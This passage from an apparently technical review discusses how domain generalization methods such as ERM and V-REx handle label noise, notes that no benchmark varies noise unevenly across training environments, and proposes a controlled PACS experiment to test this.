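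This may also help explain why the two sets of ERM results at 25% noise differ. For PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, Qiao and Low trained without early stopping. The SEPL comparison used early stopping and got better results, even though its validation data came only from the training environments. The studies differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of early stopping. But when labels are noisy, training to perfect accuracy and then trusting the validation score is much riskier than stopping early.

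### The missing test with uneven noise

All the injected noise in these comparisons was uniform across training environments, which favours V-REx. The comparisons show how the methods cope with wrong labels, but not how they cope when one environment is much worse than the others.

Most tests that vary data quality between environments come from researchers proposing a remedy. Examples include ICorr's noisy images, RPO's damaged groups and the small problem with one noisy group used to introduce CGD. Researchers who design both the method and the test tend to pick a form of noise that the method can handle, and have less reason to tune its competitors carefully. The DL4ND experiments on VLCS used noise that was already in the data and differed widely between environments, but the method's designers ran those experiments too.

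Independent work on label noise under distribution shift is scarce. *Noise-Aware Generalization* cites only two earlier studies of how label noise affects these methods, one from 2020 and the one by Qiao and Low. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which the test data also contain classes not seen in training. In three of its settings, 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels are flipped at random. In another, half the labels are changed, mostly to similar classes such as "dog" for "horse". The settings differ in the amount and type of noise but not in which environments are noisier, and the benchmark was again introduced alongside a new method. DrugOOD, a 2023 benchmark for drug discovery, combines distribution shift with noisy measurements and could be a more realistic starting point.

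A direct test would hold the total number of wrong labels fixed and change only how they are divided among the training environments. In PACS, one run could flip 25% of the labels in each of the three training environments, and another could flip 5%, 20% and 50%, adjusted for the environments' sizes to keep the total the same. The comparison should include ERM++ as well as ordinary ERM, give every method the same tuning budget, and report results for models chosen with and without data from the test environment.
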